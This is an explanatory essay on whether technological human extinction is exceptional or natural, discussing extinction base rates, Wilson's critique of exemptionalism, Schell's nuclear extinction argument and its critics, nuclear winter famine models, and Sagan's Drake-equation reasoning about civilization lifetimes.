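# Is the risk of human extinction from technology exceptional or natural?

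## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction is the disappearance of the human species. One view is that it would be natural, because almost every species that has lived on Earth has died out. The competing view is that technology makes the human case exceptional, because a species that can build nuclear weapons, engineered germs or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can cause its own extinction.

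Each description starts from a fact that few people dispute. The first is that nearly all species have died out. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues) cites an estimate that four billion species have evolved over the past 3.5 billion years and that some 99% of them are gone. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists the usual causes as slow environmental change, evolutionary arms races and competition with neighbouring species, with an occasional catastrophe such as an asteroid impact. The second fact is that no known species before ours could foresee its own end or build the means to cause it. The American writer Jonathan Schell started from this fact when he argued that humanity is the first species able to end itself by choice.

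These facts are compatible. Everybody dies, and a coroner still has reason to distinguish old age from poisoning. But the facts support opposite answers, and people disagree partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

### Extinction, rates and risks

*The epistemological implications of species extinction* uses Purvis and colleagues' definition of extinction, by which a species is extinct when its last member has died. The dodo is extinct in this sense. A species can also disappear without its lineage ending, if later members change so much that biologists would give them a new name. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this possibility for humans and sees no cause for concern in the change itself. The extinction people worry about is the kind that leaves no successors.

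The background extinction rate is the rate at which species die out in ordinary times, outside mass extinctions and without human influence. Barnosky and colleagues define a mass extinction as a geologically short interval in which more than three-quarters of species disappear, and five have occurred in the past 540 million years or so. Biologists usually state the rate in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. Following 10,000 species for 100 years gives one million species-years, so two extinctions in that time amount to 2 E/MSY. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses this background rate, at which the 29,400 vertebrate species in its sample would lose about nine in 150 years. For a single species, 1 E/MSY means a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. Barnosky and colleagues point out that new species make up for lost ones in ordinary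 times, but this maintains the total number of species and does not bring back any that died out.

A natural risk is a risk of extinction that our ancestors also faced, such as an asteroid impact or the eruption of a supervolcano. An anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, such as nuclear war or advanced AI. The distinction is useful because a long record of survival is evidence about dangers that were present throughout it, but poor evidence about dangers that arrived last century. Some cases combine both kinds of risk, such as a disease that emerges naturally and then spreads further because of modern technology, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention.

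"Natural" here refers only to how long a danger has existed, not to whether human beings and their works are part of nature. Someone who considers a hydrogen bomb as natural as a termite mound, because an evolved primate made it, should still classify nuclear war as an anthropogenic risk. People who argue that human extinction would be "only natural" often switch from one sense to the other.

Existential risk covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves gives two examples in which people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilization never re-emerges, or an oppressive regime uses technology to take permanent control of the world. It would therefore be a mistake to compare an estimate of existential risk directly with the extinction rate for mammals or molluscs, because the fossil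 record has no counterpart to a permanent dictatorship.

Comparisons of this kind depend on base rates. In forecasting, a base rate is how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, who might be all drivers in the same city or only those of the same age with the same type of car.

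The choice of reference class can change the answer considerably. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a textbook chapter on forecasting, estimates the chance that Joe Biden, then 288 days into his term as US president, would still hold office three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to completion, which gives 84%. Leaving out the five presidents who had left office before their 288th day raises the figure to 92%. Treating Biden as a man of 78, with a yearly death rate of about 5.1%, gives roughly 85%. All three estimates are reasonable, and in this case they are close together.

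Other reference classes have the conclusion built into them. The same chapter describes a forecast that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The forecaster put him in a class of candidates who entertain the media but could never be president. No member of that class had ever won, so its base rate was zero, and the forecaster then raised it slightly because Trump was polling well.

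Either side can abuse the choice of reference class in the same way when estimating the risk of human extinction. We could compare humans with all species, with mammals, with our extinct relatives in the genus *Homo*, or with technological civilizations. The class "species able to destroy themselves with technology" has one known member, which is still alive, so its base rate of extinction is zero, but a single case is too little evidence to reassure anyone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and denies that any suitable class exists for AI, mentioning animal extinction as one that people have tried.

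### Four questions in one word

To call human extinction from technology exceptional can mean at least four things, and each has its own question:

1. Can only humans cause their own extinction?
2. Is the human extinction rate now higher than that of other species?
3. Would any technological species, on any planet, face the same danger?
4. Would human extinction matter in a way that other extinctions do not?

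Biology can help determine whether humans are the only species capable of self-extinction, meaning the end of a species through the effects of its own behaviour, intended or not. Comparing rates requires measurement where records exist and judgement elsewhere. Nobody has observed a second technological species, so claims about what such species do rest on theory. Whether our extinction would matter more is an ethical question that fossil evidence cannot settle.

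Whether only humans can cause their own extinction is a separate question from whether they are more likely than other species to die out. Even if only humans can cause their own extinction, they may not be at greater risk overall, because the abilities that create new dangers may also reduce old ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow that modern technology, a wide habitat range and a large population may have lowered several natural risks. A frog species confined to one valley has no dangerous technology, but it may still be more likely than humans to die out this century. Conversely, if some animals or microbes ruin their own living conditions and die out as a result, self-extinction is not unique to humans, but the human extinction rate could still now be far above the ordinary one.

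The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that any technological species risks destroying itself, a view that also combines the exceptional and the natural. If he was right, humans are exceptional on Earth but typical of technological species in the galaxy. Their predicament would then be natural in the sense that it regularly arises when a species acquires enough power, rather than in the sense that an asteroid impact is natural.

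Greaves explains why the loss of humanity might be worse than the loss of another species, even from an impartial point of view. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species. Their intelligence has also produced technology that allowed large rises in population and living standards, and it makes them the only species with a realistic prospect of settling beyond Earth. This reasoning does not depend on the cause of extinction, so it applies equally to extinction by asteroid or by AI. A person could accept it and still think the risk from technology is small.

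Other philosophers reject or doubt the conclusion. Greaves cites Todd May and David Benatar for the view that an early end to humanity could be a net gain, given the harm that humans do to other animals. Some theories of population ethics hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, which makes it hard to say what is lost when future generations never exist. Theories that give strong priority to preventing suffering are also less likely to count extinction as bad. These arguments concern whether extinction would be bad and don't affect how probable it is.

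Greaves points out that humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is premature extinction, not extinction as such. The fact that every species dies out is therefore irrelevant, just as the fact that everyone dies is no defence to a charge of manslaughter.

### Wilson and the two kinds of exceptionalism

*Is Humanity Suicidal?*, an essay by the biologist Edward O. Wilson (1993) in the *New York Times Magazine*, contrasts the idea that humans are exempt from the natural limits on other species with the idea that humans are uniquely dangerous to the living world and so to themselves. Both are forms of human exceptionalism, but the first implies that we have little to fear from the damage we do, while the second implies that we have a great deal to fear from it.

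Wilson opens by imagining alien scientists on Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, who have watched Earth for millions of years, waiting for a change that takes only a few centuries. Forests shrink to less than half their original cover, carbon dioxide rises, and the night side of the planet lights up. The aliens would think it almost inevitable that some large animal would eventually gain control of the Earth. Wilson thinks it bad luck that the animal was a tribal, meat-eating primate, and he suggests, "Perhaps a law of evolution is that intelligence usually extinguishes itself."

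Wilson bases the guess on what he calls the juggernaut theory of human nature. For nearly all of the two million years of the genus *Homo*, people lived short lives in small bands, and those who attended to the near future and had children early left more descendants. Disasters that came once in several centuries were forgotten or turned into myth. Natural selection thus produced a mind that looks ahead one or two generations at most and puts self, family and tribe before the rest of the world. Population and technology now grow exponentially, so people with such minds get little warning. Wilson illustrates this with a riddle about a pond where the lily pads double daily and fill the water on the thirtieth day, so the pond is only half full on the twenty-ninth.

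Wilson does not choose between two theories. One is that intelligence itself tends to destroy the species that have it, which would put any technological species at risk. The other is that the danger comes from intelligence in "the wrong kind of species". In that case the danger is particular to humans, and a gentler species that thought further ahead might have avoided it. The evolutionary story supports the second theory better, since it covers only the history of one lineage.

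Wilson uses "exemptionalism" for the belief that human intelligence and spirit have freed our species from the ecological laws that bind all others. Its adherents would meet land shortages by desalting seawater with fusion power and irrigating the deserts. They dismiss the loss of other species as "nature's way", with humanity only the latest of many exterminating agents. It is odd to treat humans as ordinary when they do damage but as extraordinary when that damage might come back to them. In Save the Pine Bush's *From a key observer of life*, Wilson later replied to the "nature's way" argument that species died out about as fast as new ones appeared before humans, and that people have since sped up extinction a thousandfold. His reply counters complacency about other species but doesn't establish how likely our own extinction is.

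The word is older than Wilson's essay. The sociologist Riley Dunlap (2008) recalls in *Promoting a Paradigm Change* that in 1978 he and William Catton gave the name "Human Exceptionalism Paradigm" to their discipline's habit of treating modern societies as independent of their physical environment. A year later, in *Environmental Sociology*, Dunlap and Catton (1979) changed "Exceptionalism" to "Exemptionalism". They explained that they were denying only that culture, technology, language and elaborate social organization exempt *Homo sapiens* from ecological constraints, not that it is an exceptional species. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is Humanity Suicidal?*, a later article on Wilson's essay, still calls his opponents "exceptionalists".

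Wilson's own case against exemption rests on a difference between the non-living and the living environment. Humans can learn to regulate the non-living environment. They can restore most of the ozone layer by giving up the chemicals that destroy it, and can in principle reduce carbon dioxide, though with far more difficulty and expense. They have no such control over ecosystems. Wilson asks the reader to imagine that the last remnant of a rainforest is about to be felled, and that a team of biologists is told to save its species in zoos, gardens and liquid nitrogen and reassemble the forest later. The remnant might hold 300 species of bird, 50,000 of beetle, 5,000 of fungus and tens of thousands of bacteria. Many cannot live without particular partners, and nobody knows in what order they would have to be returned. Wilson thinks that even thousands of biologists with a billion dollars could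 not complete the task.

This is a strong argument against the exemptionalist claim that ingenuity will solve each problem as it comes, because one vital system that nobody can repair or replace is enough to refute that claim. It is a much weaker argument about extinction. Wilson shows that people cannot rebuild a rainforest, but not how many rainforests they need to survive. He admits that biologists poorly understand what ecosystems do for us, and the essay's case for caution rests largely on that ignorance.

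Wilson does not predict extinction either. He asks whether the drive to conquer the environment and multiply is so deeply rooted in human genes that nothing can stop it. In his opinion, humanity is not suicidal, "at least not in the sense just stated". He thinks people are clever enough and have enough time to avoid any environmental catastrophe that would threaten civilization, although many will suffer whatever happens. His grounds for hope include the 1992 Rio conference, which drew more than 120 heads of government, and a population growth rate that was falling on every continent. He expects humanity to pass through a bottleneck of perhaps 50 to 100 years, if population growth halts and people use resources more wisely.

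So Wilson rejects the exemption and accepts the danger, but denies that it amounts to a death sentence. His optimism extends only to environmental harm, which builds up over decades as a by-product of people wanting food, land and children. Nobody decides that humanity should end, and there is time to notice the harm and change course, whereas a nuclear war could begin with a decision and allow no such time.

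## Schell's argument that humanity is the first species able to end itself by choice

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) described what such a decision could do. The book first appeared in the *New Yorker* and became a bestseller. According to *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021), it prompted a coordinated response from the Reagan White House. By Schell's count, the world then held about 50,000 nuclear warheads with a combined yield of roughly 20,000 megatons. One megaton equals the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, or about 80 Hiroshima bombs.

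### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

Schell imagines a world council with full power to save humanity from nuclear weapons. It orders the destruction of every warhead, but nations could build new ones within months. Destroying the weapons factories, and then the factories that make those factories, would delay rearmament by a few decades at most. Burning the blueprints would achieve little, because physicists could draw them again. The council would have to suppress most of modern physics, and Schell sees no way for a species to forget something on purpose. Scientists also tend to recover lost discoveries, since several of them often make the same discovery independently.

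Schell concludes that self-extinction will never again be beyond our reach. He pictures a clock that shows how much time people can be sure they have left. With missiles ready to launch, it stands a fraction of a second before midnight. Storing the warheads away from their launchers would add the time needed to put them back, and scrapping them would add the time needed to build more. Good political arrangements might eventually add centuries, but no generation could ever do without the clock. Emigrating to space would not help, since the emigrants would still know how to build the weapons.

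This claim is about what people are able to do, not how likely they are to do it, so the risk could fall for decades even if the ability is permanent. The claim is also less certain than Schell suggests. Building a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge of physics, and governments can control materials more easily than ideas. Van Munster and Sylvest treat the impossibility of uninventing nuclear weapons as Schell's assumption and cite other scholarship that takes a different view.

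Schell traces the danger to human curiosity and the energy locked in matter, neither of which has much to do with being a primate. On his account, any sufficiently curious species would find the same physics, which is close to what Sagan believed. Wilson, by contrast, put much of the blame on the evolved human mind.

### A danger to the biosphere

Schell argues that if a nuclear war caused human extinction, it would do so by making the planet unfit for human life. He calls it exceedingly unlikely that the blast, heat and radiation from the explosions would reach every person in the world.

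Schell describes three direct effects of nuclear war on the whole Earth. Some fallout would circulate at high altitude and come down over months or years, dust would cool the surface, and the explosions would damage the ozone layer. He gives the ozone damage the most weight. A nuclear fireball burns nitrogen in the air, and its heat carries the resulting oxides of nitrogen into the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Schell relied on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would remove 30 to 70% of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40% over the Southern.

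At the top of that range, ten minutes outdoors would bring incapacitating sunburn, so survivors who left their shelters to grow food would have to go straight back in. People could wear goggles, but repeated burns to the cornea would blind animals. Blinded insects would no longer pollinate plants. Schell also reports experiments on a single-celled alga that dives when the sun comes out. If ozone fell by as little as 16%, ultraviolet light would kill the alga before it had swum deep enough.

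Schell presents nuclear war as the extreme case of a wider ecological danger that includes global heating from carbon dioxide. Nuclear war differs from the other threats in its suddenness.

The ecological route makes nuclear extinction look more like other extinctions, since humans would die out from changes in their surroundings that came too fast for them to adapt. It would still be unusual because humans would have caused those changes themselves.

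### No fixed term

Schell rejects the comparison between human extinction and the death of an individual, which people who call extinction natural often make. An organism moves towards death from birth as part of its design, and its body wears out with age. A species has no set lifespan and can last as long as its surroundings allow, so we cannot infer from its age that it is near its end.

This is a good reply to the idea that humanity has a fixed lifespan. But Schell overstates the point when he later calls the species "biologically immortal". A radioactive atom does not age either, yet it will almost certainly decay if we wait long enough. The extinction of about 99% of all species shows that a species with no built-in lifespan is still likely to die out in the long run.

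Schell then contrasts human power with evolution. Evolution and science both depend on information passed from one generation to the next, through genes in evolution and through brains in science. Evolution has used this information to multiply the forms of life over billions of years, but human technology, if nobody guides it, tends to reduce them, and it changes too quickly for evolution to fill the niches it empties. Schell concludes that death has become a "counter-evolutionary force" that can destroy in hours what evolution took billions of years to build.

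Schell's case for human exceptionalism rests more on a transfer of control than on the scale of destruction. In his view, the fate of life on Earth has passed from slow, unconscious processes to the judgments and moods of one species. People decide whether to launch missiles, whereas an asteroid follows the laws of motion. This is a stronger contrast than speed, which alone doesn't distinguish technology from nature. An asteroid also destroys in hours, and Schell himself says that abrupt disturbances in the geological past wiped out hundreds of thousands of species.

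### What Schell grants to the opposing view

Schell concedes much to those who see human extinction as one more natural event. He thinks that human extinction, viewed objectively as an episode in the history of life, might be a limited setback, perhaps no greater than the loss of the dinosaurs. It would still be the first extinction "to result from a deliberate action taken by the creature extinguished". The loss appears immense only from within human life, which is the position from which we view it.

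Schell claims only that no other species has ended itself by a deliberate act, which allows that some may have done so unknowingly. A species that ate all its food and starved would not be a counterexample, because its members could not have known what they were doing. Schell remarks that the last passenger pigeon had no way of knowing that it was the last.

"Deliberate" also describes the action that causes the extinction, not the extinction itself. Schell thinks that nobody sane could intend to exterminate humanity, and that it could happen only as a "side effect" of something people do intend, such as defending their country, liberty or socialism. A man who races his car through a village and kills a child chose to race but didn't mean to kill. In the same way, governments could choose to fire their weapons, knowing that this might end the species, without wanting it to end. Unlike an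 asteroid impact, the extinction would result from a human choice, but nobody would have planned it.

Even the decision to fire might be based on a mistake. Schell reports that American nuclear forces went on the early stages of alert three times within a couple of years. A faulty computer chip caused two of the alerts, and the third began when someone accidentally fed a test tape of a missile attack into the warning system. An officer who launched on such evidence would be acting deliberately, but in response to an attack that wasn't happening.

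It is also unclear who would be choosing. Schell usually writes that "we" are preparing our own extinction. Martin (1983) replied in *The fate of extinction arguments* that the responsibility lies mainly with structures of power and the elites who run them. Martin was active in the peace movement, so he had no wish to play down the danger of war. Schell does accept that the United States and the Soviet Union bore the main responsibility, and that people elsewhere were to blame only for failing to act. Still, a farmer in Peru who died in a nuclear winter would have had no part in the choice, and it is a further question whether a whole species can choose at all.

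### Deaths and missing generations

Schell uses two imaginary catastrophes to show what extinction adds to mass death. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and their descendants may one day restore the population. In the other, a substance gets into the environment and sterilizes everyone without otherwise harming them or shortening their lives, and humanity gradually dies out.

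In the first case many people die but humanity survives, while in the second humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed. Anyone who finds the second case terrible must therefore object to something other than killing. Schell calls the loss of every generation that would otherwise have followed "the second death". A nuclear extinction would cause both losses, and he fears that the number of deaths would obscure the loss of future generations.

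Schell recognizes that extinction, the greatest of misfortunes, does not seem to happen to anybody, because the living would be dead and the unborn would never exist. His answer to this difficulty draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote of a "common world" of institutions, knowledge and art that each generation enters at birth and leaves behind at death. People act partly for the sake of this world, so the prospect of its ending harms them now and gives them a reason to care.

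The sterilization case, like Greaves's reasons for thinking human extinction especially bad, applies whatever the cause. A natural virus that made everyone infertile would prevent the same generations from being born. Schell connects the case to weapons through responsibility, arguing that no earlier generation could decide whether there would be later ones, so none had to ask what it owed them.

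### Could nuclear war cause extinction?

Schell's claim that humans can already end themselves depends on the factual premise that a full-scale nuclear war "could" lead to extinction. He says it would be a misrepresentation either to call extinction certain or to rule it out. He accepts that there are substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. There might be no war, the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the biosphere might survive even severe effects.

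Schell goes no further because nobody can run the experiment. We have only one Earth, and a test that showed how many megatons it takes to exterminate humanity would kill everyone. He also points out that the dangers of fallout, the electromagnetic pulse and ozone loss had each surprised scientists, and he expects more surprises.

Martin had read the same scientific sources and found nothing in them to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. He objected partly to the claims about ozone. Only explosions of more than about a megaton lift much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, and both superpowers had been replacing their largest warheads with more, smaller ones. He also doubted that ozone loss would blind the world's animals, because the equator has only about half as much ozone overhead as the middle latitudes, and blindness is not known to be more common there.

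Martin's other calculations concern the direct effects. Schell had considered an attack of 10,000 megatons on the United States, with fallout spread evenly across the country. Martin replied that real fallout would be patchy and that an ordinary basement could cut the dose by a factor of ten or more. He put the Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and the American one at 3,500. He calculated that killing most people on Earth would take 10,000 megatons each on the United States, Europe and China, which is more than even Schell's higher figure of 20,000 megatons for the whole world.

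Martin's worst case was about 500 million direct deaths, with perhaps several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down. About four billion people would survive, most of them uninjured. He accused Schell of repeatedly choosing the worst interpretation and then treating it as settled. That criticism is fair to much of the book's detail but less fair to its conclusion, which claims only that extinction could happen.

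Neither Schell nor Martin gave much weight to smoke, which scientists now consider the main danger. A few months after Schell's book came out, Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block out sunlight for months. Martin mentioned their work but expected the smoke to cause starvation only in some regions. By the end of 1983, Sagan and others were warning that the resulting cold and dark, soon known as nuclear winter, might even end the species. Van Munster and Sylvest report that critics at the time accepted that mass starvation was possible but thought it would not cause extinction.

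Death tolls in recent famine models are far higher than Martin's. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Average calorie production would fall by 90% about four years after the larger war, Common Dreams (2022) reported. More than five million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and Xia and colleagues found that fishing and livestock could not make up for the lost crops. Measures such as wasting less food would help only a little.

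These estimates concern people far from the explosions, whom Martin had thought fairly safe. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes five billion deaths from famine as a worst case. The world had about eight billion people in 2022, so even that would leave about three billion, minus those killed by the bombs. For humanity to go extinct, every remaining group would have to die out, including those with the best land and the best access to the sea.

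The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), is more cautious about the models. Congress requested it in 2021, and it came out in June 2025 (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). It traces the effects of nuclear war from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, with uncertainty accumulating at each step. For example, scientists know little about how much material in a modern city would burn, or how much of the soot would be washed out by rain before reaching the stratosphere.

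The National Academies committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now hold. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000, on the assumption that countries would fire about half of what they have. The committee concluded that nobody can yet calculate the precise results of a given war, and it called for systematic comparisons between models. It did no modelling and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes, so the review has no death toll to compare with the five billion. The review's terms also excluded radioactive fallout.

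The review partly supports Schell on ozone. It predicts that both nitrogen oxides and smoke would deplete the ozone layer, so the move to smaller warheads reduces the danger less than Martin thought. Other species might fare worse than humans. An opinion article on Common Dreams quotes a warning from science academies that the worst cases could destroy whole ecosystems and approach "the scale of a mass extinction".

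The evidence suggests that a large nuclear war could kill most people but probably would not kill everyone. Extinction remains possible, because the models are uncertain and nobody has tested how famine, fallout, disease and social collapse would act together. But if today's arsenals can't end the species, humans don't yet have the power Schell attributed to them, at least not through nuclear weapons. He admitted that nobody could say exactly when humanity gained that power or would gain it.

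His argument would then apply to whichever technology does cross it. Martin thought biological warfare, genetic engineering and some ecological changes were more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, though he had not studied them as closely. Schell also noted that biology had once seemed harmless compared with physics, but that genetics had made this less certain.

### A fraction of infinity

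Schell argues that even a small chance of extinction is morally the same as the certainty of it. The risk may be a fraction, he writes, but the stake is infinite, "and a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concludes that we must treat nuclear weapons as though we knew that their use would end the species.

The expected loss from a gamble is the probability of losing multiplied by the size of the loss. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any probability above zero, so a chance of one in a billion counts as much as a chance of one in two.

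This reasoning applies too broadly. An asteroid also has some chance of ending humanity, so we would have to treat that as certain. Disarmament could lead to extinction too, if rival states rushed to rebuild their weapons in a crisis and then used them. Every option then has the same infinite expected loss, so the argument gives us no reason to prefer one over another. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected in 1986 that Schell had performed "a verbal sleight-of-hand" that led to a dubious moral equivalence, as van Munster and Sylvest report.

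The argument also conflicts with the rest of Schell's book. If a fraction of infinity is always infinity, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% achieves nothing. Schell says the risk can never fall to zero, because knowledge of nuclear weapons is permanent. Yet he supports arms-control talks as short-term relief, and he imagines a clock on which every step that gives humanity more time counts as a gain. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that states could scrap their weapons and still deter one another through their ability to rebuild them, which makes sense only if a smaller risk of extinction is better than a larger one.

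Schell calls the infinite stake a mathematical analogy, and his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the loss is finite, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting future generations. That justifies spending heavily on prevention, and a finite loss still lets us compare one danger with another. Schell gives a better reason for caution in the same passage when he argues that nobody would get a second chance. People usually learn to manage a danger by surviving their mistakes, which would be impossible after extinction.

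Schell also sees that if preventing extinction justifies any means short of extinction, a government can excuse almost any abuse as a defence of the species. He recalls that in the 1970s the Soviet authorities denounced their critics as wreckers of détente, and Richard Nixon invited Americans to accept violations of the Constitution as a small sacrifice for peace. Schell therefore denies that humanity's survival justifies crimes. His position limits what people may do to reduce a risk, but it does not help them decide which risks to reduce first.

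### The 2021 reappraisal

Van Munster and Sylvest, writing in the *Review of International Studies*, argue that scholars of international relations wrongly dismissed Schell as naive. He accepted that deterrence had probably helped to restrain the superpowers, and he doubted that a world state was achievable. They value him most for treating nuclear war as an ecological problem well before most writers on security did, and for treating extinction as different in kind from a very large number of deaths. The second idea builds on Arendt's concept of natality, the capacity of each new generation to begin something new. Arendt had also encouraged Schell to write about nuclear war when he asked why she had not.

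They also find a tension in Schell's work. He sometimes treats extinction as a purely human matter, because he thought only humans give things value, and sometimes as a disaster for the whole living world. He moved towards the wider view with age and was working on a book about climate change when he died in 2014. But he never gave up the idea that humans are the Earth's "chief valuer". He thought this made them more responsible for other species, and he feared that overconfidence in human power would be fatal to humans and other species alike.

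Schell's later view fits less easily with the claim that humanity would end itself by a deliberate act. In 2007 he described global warming as the product of business as usual, which people cause merely by living their lives. Unlike a nuclear attack, warming happens without anyone ordering it, as does the environmental harm that worried Wilson. The people who cause it are in some ways like an animal that exhausts its food, except that they can foresee the result.

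## Sagan's argument that any technological species risks destroying itself

The astronomer Carl Sagan came to the risk of self-destruction while estimating how many civilizations in the Galaxy might be sending radio signals. The estimate depended mostly on how long such civilizations survive, and Sagan suspected that many do not survive for long.

### The Drake equation

In November 1961 about ten scientists met at Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss the search for intelligence on other worlds. The radio astronomer Frank Drake had made the first such search the year before. His agenda for the meeting, as Shostak recounts in *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* (2009), was an equation for the number of civilizations (N) that we could now detect:

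N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Sagan was at the meeting, and Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, gave a value for each term.

| Term | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 10 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 1 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life in each system | 1 |
| fl | Share of suitable planets on which life begins | 1 |
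| fi | Share of those on which intelligent beings able to handle objects evolve | 0.1 |
| fc | Share of those on which a technical civilization arises | 0.1 |
| L | Mean lifetime of a technical civilization, in years | 10 million |

The first six terms multiply to 0.1, so one new technical civilization appears every ten years. Multiplying this rate by L gives the number of civilizations that exist at one time. In the same way, a school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each for six years has 600 pupils. Sagan's values give a million civilizations.

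Sagan wrote that if the Earth's history started again, the chain of improbable events that led to humans would almost certainly not recur. But he thought intelligence and the ability to make things were so useful that natural selection would often produce them by other routes. On Earth, only one group of animals has both. Whales and dolphins, for example, have large brains but can do little with objects. Humans are therefore unusual on Earth, but Sagan's figures imply that there are about a million other technological species elsewhere.

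Sagan wrote that a technical civilization has high survival value, "at least up to a point", a reservation he kept for the rest of his life. Beyond that point he considered two extremes. A civilization might destroy itself within about 100 years of becoming able to communicate with other stars, or it might learn to live with itself and last more than 100 million years. He thought a civilization that survived the first century would be unlikely to destroy itself later. The short lifetime would mean fewer than ten civilizations in the Galaxy, and the long one more than ten million.

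Sagan also allowed that some species might settle their national conflicts and set up a planetary government before they invented weapons of mass destruction. This places him between Wilson's two theories, because in his view technology endangers any species, but how much depends on the species' politics when it invents the weapons.

### What an average lifetime hides

Sagan was partly answering the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who had published a gloomier estimate in *Science* in 1961. Von Hoerner listed five possible fates for a technical civilization and gave each a probability and a typical lifetime. The last column below is the product of the two.

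| Fate | Probability | Lifetime in years | Years added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 0% | – | 0 |

The mean lifetime of these technical civilizations is about 6,500 years. But 65% of them destroy themselves within roughly a century, and their lifetimes contribute only 23 years to the mean. Most therefore last a few decades, rather than the thousands of years one would expect from the mean alone.

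The gap grows as the survivors live longer. If 99% of civilizations last 100 years and 1% last 100 million, the mean lifetime is 0.99 × 100 plus 0.01 × 100,000,000, or about a million years, while the typical lifetime is still 100 years. At Sagan's birth rate of one every ten years, the Galaxy would hold about 100,000 civilizations at any time, and only about ten of them would be short-lived. Nearly every civilization we could hear from would be an ancient survivor. The Galaxy could therefore be crowded even if a species that has just built its first radio telescope has a 99% chance of destroying itself early.

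Sagan's average lifetime of ten million years also comes mostly from a few long-lived civilizations. He judged that "at least a few per cent" of advanced civilizations avoid self-destruction, loss of interest and natural catastrophe, and that these last about as long as stars do. If only a few per cent do, more than nine in ten fail. Sagan was hopeful about finding someone to talk to, which depends on the average lifetime, but his estimate gave him no reason to be hopeful about any particular new civilization.

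*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) reports a simulation with a similar result. The simulation generated ten million civilization lifetimes, assuming that the risk of ending changes after 1,000 years and then declines after 10,000. The median lifetime was about 800 years, but just over 1% exceeded a million years. The simulation illustrates how such a distribution behaves and does not estimate how long real civilizations last.

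Sagan roughly doubled the length of a book on the same questions by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii to produce *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). In a passage that Shermer quotes in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, Sagan kept his estimate that civilizations last ten million years on average, counting "both short-lived and long-lived" ones. According to *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), Shklovskii later gave up on the search because he had come to believe that civilizations destroy themselves too soon to make contact. Both men had used the same equation, and no discovery about other civilizations accounted for their disagreement.

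### Technological adolescence

Sagan brought the calculation to a mass audience in *Cosmos*, his 1980 book and television series. He now estimated that technical civilizations had arisen on about a billion planets in the Galaxy. About ten would exist today if each lasted only a few decades out of its planet's billions of years, but millions would exist if even one in a hundred survived what he called its technological adolescence.

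The metaphor of adolescence implies two things that the equation does not. Everyone who grows up goes through adolescence, so the danger would be a normal stage in the life of a technological species. Adolescence also ends, so a species that survived it could expect to be safer afterwards. L is only a number of years, and its mean could be a million years even if the danger never faded. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence.

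### Five hundred trillion people

By 1983 Sagan was one of the scientists warning of nuclear winter, which raised the possibility of human extinction. Some people held that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million, since about ten times as many people would die. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) replied that this left out the people who would never be born. He put their number at some 500 trillion, which made the stakes finite, whereas Schell had treated them as infinite.

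Sagan assumed an average life of about 100 years and a constant population, which was then a little under five billion. He gave humanity ten million years, which he called typical for a successful species. That is 100,000 lifetimes, and 100,000 times five billion is 500 trillion lives. A war that killed 500 million people would take a millionth as many, which explains his statement that the stakes of extinction are a million times greater.

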